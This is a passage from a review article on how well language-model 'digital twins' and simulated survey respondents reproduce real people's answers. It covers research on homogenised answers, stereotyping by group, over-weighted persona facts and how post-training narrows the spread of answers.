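| Real people | YYYY, YYYN, NNNN, NNNY | 0.25 (to another real person) | 1 |
| Each answer drawn independently | YNYN, NYNY, YNNY, NYYN | 0.50 | 2 |
| Everybody religious | YYYY, YYYN, YYYN, YYYY | 0.75 | 3 |

The independent draws have exactly the right proportions, half yes and half no on every question, but they produce one person who believes in God and hell without believing in heaven. Everyone in the other simulation is plausible, but it does worse because it includes no one similar to either unbeliever.

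Kumagae and Kaneko's measure, the respondent coverage gap, works in nearly the same way:

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated respondent ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person

The score uses the distance that only 5% of people exceed, rather than the largest distance, so that a few very unusual people don't determine the result. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another sample of real people would.

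The researchers tested six fairly small or inexpensive models on 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 ANES. The models simulated 100 respondents for each group of people who shared up to eight attributes. For comparison, the researchers drew answers to each question independently, in the same proportions as the group's real answers. They also used a copula, a statistical method that reproduces those proportions and the relationships between pairs of questions.

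| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The six models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The six models with their proportions corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

Independent draws beat every model, which is surprising because each answer is drawn without regard to the others. The last row helps to explain why. Independent draws use the real proportions on every question, while the models' proportions are estimates. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' proportions question by question, all six models overtook the independent draws. The models' answers therefore reflected something about which answers go together, but errors on single questions outweighed this advantage.

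The comparison also favored the statistical methods, because they used real answers from the group they were imitating. It shows how far the models are from covering the population, but the statistical methods aren't a practical alternative when nobody has run the survey.

The models failed in two ways. As in the "everybody religious" simulation, the respondents produced by Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were close to some real people, but other real people had no simulated respondent close to them. On the ANES, the other three models also produced respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

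Simulating more people improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100, independent draws reached 1.00 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups, but the three models tested at that size still scored 1.09 to 1.13. Using larger models, allowing more reasoning, or showing a model all of its earlier answers as the same person sometimes brought the score level with independent draws or slightly below, but no setting beat the copula.

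### Answers that fit together too well

Psychologists usually measure a trait with several questions, so they depend on the relationships between answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) examined these relationships in simulated answers from 37 models. The real answers came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. For the main comparison, each model received facts about 100 of these people, such as their age, job level and sector. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) extended the comparison to 47 models that answer in text, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

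The simulated employees avoided the ends of the scales. On average, they chose an end point 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. Their answers also agreed too well with one another:

| | Real people | Typical model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one person's answers across questions | 1.19 points | 0.79 points |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.22 | 0.36 |
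| Share of variation along one main dimension | 28% | 49% |
| Cronbach's alpha of the short scales | 0.81 | 0.88 |

So much of the simulated employees' variation lies along one dimension because they tended to be either positive or negative about everything, whereas a real employee can love the work and dread a reorganisation. Cronbach's alpha, in the last row, is high partly because the simulated respondents are too simple. It measures how consistently the questions in a scale go together, and a high value usually counts in the scale's favour, so a researcher trying out a new questionnaire would probably be pleased with this result.

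These extra connections can also lead to false findings. Among the real employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and the more engaged rated their own performance higher. The models' answers showed the same pattern, but the typical effect was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven similar chains that showed no clear effect in the human data. Four of them showed a significant effect in the models' pooled answers. The researchers also used simulated answers to build a formula for predicting performance, but its predictions for real people were on average worse than guessing the mean.

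The models were also very consistent when they answered repeatedly as the same person. Thirty-one models answered 20 times for each of 30 employees. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect repetition, the median model scored 0.87, compared with 0.78 for people in earlier research. The models' scores ranged widely, from 0.52 to 0.93.

The follow-up measured the variety in these repeated answers by their entropy, which was 0.32 for the typical model. That is equivalent to choosing evenly among e^0.32, or 1.4, options. Answers from different real people had an entropy of 1.36, equivalent to 3.9 options. You would expect one person's answers to vary less than a whole population's, but the models' answers varied far too little even for one person. A model's 20 repeats predicted a particular employee's answer 41 to 104% worse than the frequencies of other employees' answers did.

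Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive language model releases in ten product lines, scoring each release for overall similarity to the human data. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five lines, and clearly higher in none. However, the human data come from one small sample in one country, collected in March and April 2020, around the start of the first Covid lockdown, when attitudes to change at work may have been unusual.

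Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found related faults in twins of Americans, built from much richer records. In one task, the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome. About 30% of people do so, but all the twins did. In another, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own. In the five models with reported refusal rates, between 0.2 and 9.4% of twins refused it.

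Zhang and Ma also tested whether personality questions measure the same thing in twins as in people. The questions often fell into roughly the expected groups, one for each of the Big Five traits, and Gemma 4 31B reproduced all five groups whatever information it had about the person. But with every model, more than half the questions had a link to their trait that differed in strength from the link in people, and it was often stronger. The same difference between two scores may therefore not mean the same thing for twins as for people.

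### Where variety survived

In the Singapore study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers about homosexuality was 66 to 70% of the human figure, a higher share than on any other question. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 has learned that this is the one moral question on which Singapore is openly divided. The simulated respondents were more accepting than real people, averaging 5.0 with slow sampling and 4.2 with fast sampling, compared with 3.4. A realistic amount of disagreement also doesn't show that the model assigned each view to the right people.

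*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success, in a shopping experiment. It used unpublished data from 2010 on 52 young Koreans who had imagined buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. Ten models simulated which of three brands people would choose and how many packs they would buy. The paper compares the models with a simple rule that ignores the promotion and always predicts the overall human distribution.

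For brand choice, five of the ten models came closer to people's choices than that rule did, and the best was much closer. No model beat the rule for quantity. The best model's distribution was 1.5 packs away from the human one on average, compared with 0.6 for the rule. The models adjusted the typical number of packs to each promotion, but their responses varied too little around that number. Four models had every simulated respondent buy something.

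The prompts probably explain much of the difference. They stated each person's brand preferences, for example 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third, so they gave the model the variety in brand choice directly. For quantity, the prompts gave only indirect clues, such as how many packs the person usually bought in a week. The experiment covered 52 people in their twenties and one product, so it can't establish how far this applies to other people or products.

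Making simulated answers more varied can also make the correlations between them less realistic. The October audit included 14 "decision models", which give a probability for each point on a scale instead of writing an answer. When the researchers drew answers at random from these probabilities, the distribution on each question came much closer to the human one for all 14 models, but the pattern of correlations between questions became less human. Each answer was drawn separately, so the added variation had little to do with what kind of person was answering.

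### When simulated judges agree

Simulated users may agree with one another only because the same model wrote all their verdicts. If a developer shows two replies to 100 simulated users and 95 prefer the same one, that is weaker evidence that the reply is popular than the same result from 100 randomly chosen people. In an extreme case from the Singapore study, all 60,360 simulated respondents agreed about benefit fraud, even though the people they represented did not all agree.

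A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If every judge is equally accurate and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 judges and a ρ of 0.5, the result is about 2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ for simulated users who compare chatbot replies. But personas that share a model are likely to share many of its errors.

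Combining several models may help less than expected, even when different companies made them. On Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's overall measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, two models' samples scored 0.73 on average when compared with each other, while the median model's sample scored 0.71 against the human data. Averaging all the models' answers for each employee gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's. The researchers think this is probably because the models make similar mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. But averaging always removes some variation, so this is a harsh test of combining models, and a majority vote between two replies might do better.

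Asking the same simulated user again doesn't solve the problem either. In all 31 models tested this way, the 20 repeated answers for one employee predicted that employee less well than the model's answers for all 30 employees combined did. If a simulated judge gives the same verdict 20 times, the model is consistent, but the real person may be undecided or may firmly prefer the other reply.

A simple first check on a unanimous panel is to run the model with an empty persona. If it picks the same reply with no information about anyone, the 95 votes may be little more than its default choice repeated. If it picks the other reply, the personas changed the result, but only data from real users can show whether the change brought it closer to those users' preferences.

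## Does the model answer for the person or for their group?

Simulated people can vary too little within a party, age group or race and still differ too much between groups. Stereotyping means predicting someone's answer from their group. It often occurs alongside homogenisation, where simulated people are too alike, but it can also exaggerate the differences between groups.

Suppose four Greens and four Conservatives rate their support for a flight tax on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are their answers beside those of two imaginary simulations.

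| | Greens | Conservatives | Variance within parties | Variance between parties | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Homogenised | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotyped | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The total is the sum of the two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

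The stereotyped simulation has the right average and total variance, so it would pass both of the usual checks. But it widens the gap between the parties from the real 40 points to 60, and nobody in it disagrees with their own party. A researcher would have to measure the spread within each party to notice this.

The stereotyped simulation predicts that the Conservative who rates the tax at 60 opposes it, but it still predicts individuals better overall than the homogenised simulation does, with an average squared error of 600 against 900. Predicting each person's rating from their party's true average would reduce the error to 500, while predicting 100 for every Green and 0 for every Conservative would raise it to 1,400. When the two groups are the same size and the simulated overall average is correct, predicting from the group is more accurate than ignoring it as long as the simulated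 gap between the group averages is less than twice the real one.

### Simulated polls

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center tested whether surveys of digital twins could match high-quality opinion polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. It also reports that they tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites Pew's finding that the twins matched people's answers about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

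Exaggerated gaps and near-universal answers could have the same simple cause. Suppose each twin gives whichever answer is more common in its party.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Question 1, twins | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Question 2, real people | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Question 2, twins | 100% | 100% | none |

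The same rule turns a mild disagreement into total opposition on one question and total agreement on the other. Real models aren't this extreme, but any tendency to favor the most likely answer would push the results in these directions.

But the rule is sensible for a proxy judge. On the first question, it gets 60% of people right. A twin that picked answers at random in the true proportions would produce a perfect poll but get only 52% of people right (0.6² + 0.4²). A simulation can therefore stereotype people because it makes its best guess about each person.

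Whether models exaggerate or understate group differences seems to depend on the topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics such as health, crime and politics. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. They exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. Their answers rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

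Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. The stereotyped simulation of Greens and Conservatives did better, since it still beat the overall average. Exaggeration can't be the only reason, because even a compressed difference in the right direction would be better than none. Some of the differences must have pointed the wrong way, or the models' answers were too high or too low for everybody.

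Two tests by the polling firm Verasight found opposite errors. In the first, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 percentage points, the news site Futurism reported. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* gives the average error for demographic groups in that test as 8 points. In the later test, by Morris and colleagues, a simulation called THESEUS pulled every party group towards an even split. Its error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the public as a whole, probably because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but other tests have found similar errors for groups.

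A larger simulated sample wouldn't correct such errors. THESEUS had an average error of 6.8 points with 500 agents and 6.7 with 5,000.

### How much does the persona determine?

A persona should influence a simulated person's answer about as much as the same facts influence a real person's. Suchecki and Florès tested this by basing each simulated respondent on one participant in the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used 14,000 participants, 500 from each of 28 countries, and 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

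Each persona contained 31 facts: the person's country, nine facts about their life (such as age, health and household size), and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. The values included following rules, being rich and caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered each question separately, without seeing their earlier answers.

The researchers then used the same kind of ridge regression to predict the real people's answers, Gemini's answers and GPT-5-mini's answers from the 31 facts. They always tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it. The facts explained 19.2% of the variation in the real people's answers, 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's.

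Those percentages alone could mislead, because the models' answers also varied less. If a model's answers hardly vary at all, a persona can explain most of that variation and still make little difference to the answers. Suchecki and Florès therefore convert the figures to a common scale:

absolute explained variance = share explained × (variance of the model's answers ÷ variance of people's answers)

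They calculate this for each question and then average the results.

| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

As in the party example, people with different profiles differ too much and people with the same profile differ too little. GPT-5-mini loses more of the total variation, but Gemini exaggerates the effect of the persona more, so a model can do better on one fault and worse on the other. Suchecki and Florès call the exaggerated effect over-determination.

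The unexplained variation in people's answers is partly noise, and a model that missed only the noise would be doing well. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated the results assuming that as little as half of all the variation in people's answers is reliable. The persona would then explain about 38% of the reliable variation (0.192 ÷ 0.5), still far below the figures for either model.

### Close to the profile, far from the person

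Suchecki and Florès also estimated the average human answer for each profile. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the average for their profile, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's, so the models came closer to the typical answer than the people did. But the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26, respectively, with those of the person described in the persona.

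Those low figures are almost exactly what you would expect if the models had learned nothing about a person except their profile. In that case,

correlation with the person = correlation with the profile's average × correlation between that average and the person

For Gemini this gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, and for GPT-5-mini 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24. The models received only the profile, so they can't fairly be faulted for missing the rest, but they did give the profile too much weight.

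Cronbach's formula for squared error shows the cost. If the variance of people's answers is 1, then

| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | 1.35 |
| GPT-5-mini's answers | 1.21 |
| The average answer to each question | 1.00 |
| Gemini's answers, with their spread reduced to the best level | 0.92 |
| The average for the person's profile | 0.81 |

These figures are rough because they combine averages over 15 questions and ignore the tendency of each model's answers to run too high or too low. Still, Gemini's answers contain enough information to predict better than the average does, and they do worse only because they vary too much from person to person. The profile's average would be the best of these predictions, but a researcher can estimate it only after asking other people the same questions.

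### Leaning on the closest clue

The models also gave some facts too much weight. Personal values accounted for more than half of the variation that the persona explained in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The models tended to rely most on the fact closest in meaning to the question. On a question about climate change, for example, a model might rely heavily on how much the person says they care for nature, though many people who care for nature don't worry much about the climate.

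Suchecki and Florès compare this with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's framework for human judgement, which separates how well a clue predicts something from how much weight a judge gives it. A good judge gives more weight to clues that predict better. The models' selection of clues seemed to depend partly on how closely the wording resembled the question.

In a further experiment with 1,000 personas, the researchers removed the three most influential facts for each question. The personas then explained about half as much of the variation in answers, and the remaining facts made up for only 14 to 19% of what the missing ones had contributed. When the researchers removed only the most influential fact, the second most influential became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. GPT-5-mini apparently based each answer on a few facts, even with 31 available.

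Asking the model again with the same persona also failed to recover the differences between individuals. The variance among its repeated answers was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the persona couldn't explain.

The prompt may account for some of the emphasis on values, because the 21 values always came just before the question. The prompt also told the model to play "a consumer", although the questions were about politics and society. The researchers didn't try other orders or descriptions, so the exact figures may not hold for other prompts.

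### Finland, but not a particular Finn

A country is also a group, so researchers can use national surveys to test two abilities separately: predicting that Finns trust the police more than Bulgarians do, and predicting which Finns trust the police more than other Finns do. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested both on the European Social Survey, with 42 questions and 685 people from each of 30 countries.

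Wang used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. She gave them up to 20 facts about each person, including age, education, income and politics, and had them answer every question as that person. She tested the first ability by correlating the models' national averages with the real ones across the 30 countries, one question at a time. She tested the second by correlating the simulated answers with people's own answers within each country.

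These are the median correlations across countries for Qwen, which did better than Llama:

| What the prediction used | Correlation with the real national averages |
|---|---|
| Age, birth year and gender | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Age, birth year, gender and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| *No model: the average of other countries in the region* | 0.55 |
| *No model: region and national income per head* | 0.62 |

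The country's name accounted for nearly all of the correlation with the country's averages. Information about the people who lived there added nothing, and the full profile lowered the correlation. When Wang gave the people in each country a wrong nationality, the correlation with their real country's averages fell below its level when no country was named, so Qwen was using the label.

Averaging survey results from the other countries in the region ranked countries about as well as Qwen did with only the country's name, and predicted each country's average answers much more accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neighbours' average was typically off by 0.056, and Qwen, with full profiles, by 0.180. Their average was closer than Qwen on 41 of the 42 questions. This method needs surveys from neighbouring countries, which exist for Europe.

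Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers never exceeded 0.028 in the main tests. An ordinary regression using five demographic facts reached 0.210, so those facts contained some information about individuals that the models failed to use. When Wang ran the same simulation twice, 95% of the variation that Qwen produced among people in the same country was random and unrelated to differences between them.

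Accuracy on a country's average answers did not predict accuracy on individuals. Across the 42 questions, the simulated averages for Switzerland had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, but the correlation within the country was only 0.014. For Israel, the figures were 0.75 and 0.077.

### A scale read backwards

Part of the failure came from the way Wang presented the answers. On most questions the models saw only a range of numbers, with no labels explaining what the ends meant. Qwen ranked the countries roughly backwards on 11 questions, and on ten of those a low number meant more agreement.

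Labeling the ends of the scale in words removed this reversal on 22 selected questions. It also raised the median correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below what is achievable from five demographic facts. Asking Qwen to predict the described person's answer, rather than to answer as that person, made no detectable difference.

Newer and larger models would probably do better. Gemini's correlation of 0.28 with individuals in Suchecki and Florès's study is much higher, but their personas included personal values, and differences between countries also raised the correlation. Wang's experiment is better evidence of how a model can score well on groups than of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would predict a person's answers.

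### Portraits by outsiders

A model can also be wrong about the group. Both European studies cite work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who found that models misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them. A model given an identity in the prompt can reproduce the way outsiders portray the group instead of the way its members answer.

Suppose a model has to answer as a blind man. Sighted people wrote much of the text about blindness, and they may dwell on darkness and loss. He might care more about the bus that no longer stops near his house. A model that relies on sighted people's accounts to judge for him could choose a sympathetic reply when he would have preferred one with a bus timetable.

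An outsider's picture of a group can be right on average about some things. In Wang's European study, Qwen was best at ranking countries on trust in institutions and on wellbeing, which researchers and journalists write about a great deal. It did poorly on topics such as income, health and how safe people feel. After seeing the results, Wang suggested that the model had learned what people say publicly about a country rather than what residents report about themselves. This explanation is uncertain because many of the questions on the weaker topics had reversed scales, which could also account for the poor results.

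Ratto found something similar within the United States and Canada. On some questions about access to services and other everyday experiences, the models erased real differences between groups, while on others they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

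To test whether a model has learned a group's own views or outsiders' ideas of them, a researcher can ask the same questions of group members and of outsiders who answer as they imagine a member would. If the model's answers are closer to the outsiders' guesses, it is reproducing the outsiders' portrayal of the group. Comparing the model only with members would reveal an error but not its source.

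### When the group is all there is

Group information is still useful. A person's party helps a good deal in predicting how they will vote, and polls provide plenty of evidence about that link. Even THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on which party people planned to support for Congress, though it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Suchecki and Florès also describe a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models reproduced most demographic patterns in people's preferences. The models' match with individuals' preferences was modest but consistent.

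How far could such information take a proxy judge? Suppose people split evenly between two replies, and both their preferences and the judge's predictions follow a bell curve. If r is the correlation between the two, then

share of people judged correctly = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With the correlation of 0.210 that Wang got from five demographic facts, the judge would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 0.44 from all 31 facts, including values, it would be right about 64% of the time. Both correlations come from statistical models fitted to survey answers, and judgements of chatbot replies may depend less on demographics, because of what Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. It is therefore reasonable to expect a judge that knows only someone's age, education and politics to do a few percentage points better than guessing.

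That may still be useful when someone first uses an assistant and has not yet shown any preferences. Peng and colleagues' mega-study showed that collecting more facts doesn't always improve accuracy much.

Cronbach's advice about weak evidence also applies to groups. If Conservatives are slightly more likely than Greens to prefer the shorter of two replies, a judge can choose the shorter one for a Conservative when the replies are otherwise equal, but it should not choose a worse reply because it is shorter. Giving group membership more weight than this would most hurt people who differ from their group, such as the Green who rates the flight tax at 40 or the Conservative who rates it at 60. The judge can't identify these people from a group label, but it might from something they have said about flying.

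## What causes the loss of individual differences, and what reduces it?

Researchers have proposed five explanations for why simulated people lose the individual differences found among real people. Several can be true at once, but each requires a different fix.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The persona lacks the relevant fact | See whether a statistical model trained on the same facts also fails |
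| The model has the fact and doesn't use it | See whether that statistical model succeeds where the language model fails |
| The model's own answer outweighs the persona | Change the persona and see whether the answer changes |
| Training narrowed the model's answers | Compare the same model before and after training |
| The model gives its best guess | Ask it how likely each answer is |

### A good guess is close to the average

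A model that gives its best guess for each person will make people look more alike than they are, even if each guess is the best possible one. Suppose eight people rate from 0 to 100 how much detail they want in a recipe, and their personas include only whether they cook every day. The four daily cooks answer 10, 30, 50 and 70, an average of 40. The other four answer 30, 50, 70 and 90, an average of 60.

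If the model guesses g for every daily cook, then

average squared error = variance of the daily cooks' ratings + (40 − g)²

The guess affects only the second term, so the best guess is 40. In general, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average answer of everyone who matches the information the model has. As with the Greens and Conservatives, the total variance (here 600) is the sum of the variance between the groups (100) and the variance within them (500).

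The best predictions have a variance of 100, and the real ratings have a variance of 600, so the predictions' standard deviation is 0.41 times that of the ratings (√(100 ÷ 600)). The correlation between the predictions and the ratings is also 0.41, which is why the best standard deviation in Cronbach's rule depends on the correlation.

A researcher could make these predictions look more realistic by tossing a coin for each person and adding or subtracting 20 points. Another way is to learn more about each person, such as whether they have preferred long recipes before. Suppose the two people with the higher ratings in each group have preferred long recipes before.

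| Prediction | Spread ratio | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 0 | 600 |
| 40 for daily cooks, 60 for the others | 0.41 | 500 |
| The same, plus or minus 20 at random | 0.91 | 900 |
| The average for people with the same cooking habit and past preference | 0.91 | 100 |

The coin and the extra fact produce the same spread, but the coin makes the predictions worse than predicting 50 for everyone. Random variation unrelated to the person always adds its own variance to the error (here 20² = 400), so it can't improve a prediction on average. Fine-tuning similarly made the answers of Peng and colleagues' twins more varied but less informative about individuals.

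A low spread therefore doesn't prove that a model predicts badly. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) estimated how low the spread should be on six questions from the World Values Survey in 12 countries. The personas were about 60 words long and gave each person's age, gender, country, religion and broad values. Ziaei compared people who shared a persona and estimated that an ideal predictor's answers would vary only 0.31 times as much as people's answers.

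The most accurate model in the study, which Ziaei fine-tuned on other questions from the survey, had a ratio of 0.50. This is more spread than the ideal predictor would keep, although Ziaei describes it as losing half the human spread. For Britain, the model's ratio was 0.87 and the ideal was 0.35, so its answers varied more than the personas justified. For Nigeria, the ratio was 0.11 and the ideal was 0.31, so its answers varied less than even these short personas justified. The comparison is approximate because the model had to answer with one whole number, not an average.

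If a model's probabilities cover the range of likely answers but it reports only the top one, sampling from those probabilities should restore the range. Ziaei tried this with the fine-tuned model. Only 3.7% of its answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had become nearly certain of answers that the personas did little to determine, so reporting the best guess doesn't fully explain the lost range.

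### Missing facts and unused facts

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections to test whether a person's answers to 28 questions could predict their answers to 14 others. It compared conventional statistical models, trained on about 960 respondents at a time, with three language models that had no such training.

| Predictor | Exact answers matched | Spread ratio |
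|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% | – |
| Statistical model, five demographic facts | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Statistical model, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5, demographics and 28 answers | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss, demographics and 28 answers | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3, demographics and 28 answers | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The second row is a good example of a missing fact. Demographics alone were almost useless even to a model trained on people from the same survey. That model gained 11 points once it had the 28 answers, so those answers contained information that the language models mostly failed to use.

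The gap was largest on a question that asked people to place themselves from 0 (independence for Taiwan) to 10 (unification with China). The statistical model matched 56% of answers and the language models averaged 23%, even though the personas included the person's views on how fast to move towards either outcome. But the statistical model, like Ahn and colleagues' regression, had the advantage of learning from other people's answers, so some of the gap comes from the language models lacking information about how the facts in a persona relate to answers.

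Ku and colleagues note that two of the language models kept more of the variation in people's answers than the statistical model did, and suggest that these two may be the better choice when variety matters more than accuracy. The statistical model's answers varied less but predicted individuals better, and some of the language models' extra variety was error.

### When the model has an answer of its own

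A model's own knowledge or values can also override the persona. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) had a Qwen model answer as Europeans over 50, using a long-running survey of ageing and retirement. One question was how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. When the model had only demographic facts, nearly every simulated person gave the correct answer, €2,420. The published distance between the simulated and real answers implies that only about 40% of real people did. Similarly, almost all of Toubia and colleagues' twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations.

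Results on moral questions are harder to interpret. When asked about a man beating his wife, Ziaei's fine-tuned model and GPT-4o both answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, whereas Kenyans averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. This may reflect the model's own view. But 79% of the respondents gave that answer, so it was also a reasonable guess for most of them. A clearer test would state an unusual moral view in the persona and check whether the model's answer changed.

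Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't seem to help. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), GPT-4o-mini matched 40% of answers on gender issues and 41% on politics, with or without such reasoning. The paper suggests that shifting a model's stance may take further training.

### The same model before and after training

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant in several stages. Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of Tulu 3, a published training recipe. The average error is in points on the answer scales.

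| Stage | Exact answers matched | Average error | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| After training on tasks with checkable solutions | 50.6% | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Half the spread here disappeared before preference training began, though people often blame that stage for making models bland. The predictions got slightly better as the spread fell, which suggests that much of the base model's variety had little to do with the people it was simulating. All four versions did worse than always giving each question's most common answer (52.6%).

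After training on example answers, the model lost less variation in the five Western countries than in the seven others. The base model's answers varied about 1.2 times as much as people's in both groups. After training, the ratio was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others.

This is close to a controlled experiment, since each stage starts from the model before it. But the base model can't hold a conversation, so it received the questions in a different format, which could explain part of the first drop. The results also cover only one family of models.

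*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their fully trained versions on 59 questions about the American economy. Each model answered repeatedly as a member of the public and also estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. The base models produced more realistic sets of individual answers in all three pairs. For the largest pair, matching the public's answers would have required changing 27% of the base model's answers and 43% of the trained version's. The trained version estimated the percentages better, with an error of 19% against 22%. It apparently contained more information about the range of opinion but reproduced less of that range when answering as one person at a time.

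Training also increased the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, from about 0.7 times their real size in the base models to about twice their real size in the trained ones. The same training that narrows answers may therefore also produce stereotypes. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not identify which stage of training is responsible, and they too had to prompt the two kinds of model differently.

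*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 20 datasets on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic games. The researchers found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. They attribute this to two opposing effects of the training, which helps models understand the task but also makes them put too much weight on a single answer. Part of the contrast could come from the measurement, because the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the trained models to write theirs out.

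Ku and colleagues tested the effect of removing their models' tendency to refuse requests, a change that undoes only a small part of safety training. The spread of answers rose slightly for gpt-oss but fell for Gemma and Qwen. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for gpt-oss, 2.3 for Gemma and 0.1 for Qwen.

These comparisons are strong evidence that training narrows the range of simulated answers. It is only an inference that training also destroys information about individuals, because none of the comparisons measured how well a model could tell people apart before and after training. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models gave more varied answers than trained models, but their answers were also less stable and much more often invalid.

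### Restoring spread and structure

A researcher who needs realistic answers from a group as a whole can ask the model how likely each answer is and then draw one at random for each person. When Ziaei did this with GPT-4o, the spread ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34 and the overall distribution of answers became slightly more realistic. But the share of individual answers that the model matched fell from 51% to 40%, as you would expect from adding random variation.

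Random draws also made the connections between answers less realistic in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, and they leave each simulated person without stable views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured this instability against a survey that asked Americans the same policy questions ten days apart. The Americans switched sides on an issue 8% of the time. People simulated with a Qwen model switched 15 to 18% of the time when the researchers used common remedies, such as a higher randomness setting or an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

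Their alternative is to give each simulated person hidden attitudes that stay the same. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse's argument that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold consistently liberal or conservative views. The method has four steps:

1. A program randomly assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to other people with similar politics. A Democrat might be "somewhat more conservative" than fellow Democrats on climate and "noticeably more liberal" on banks. People with high interest get no such departures. Those with low interest depart from their party on about 80% of issues.
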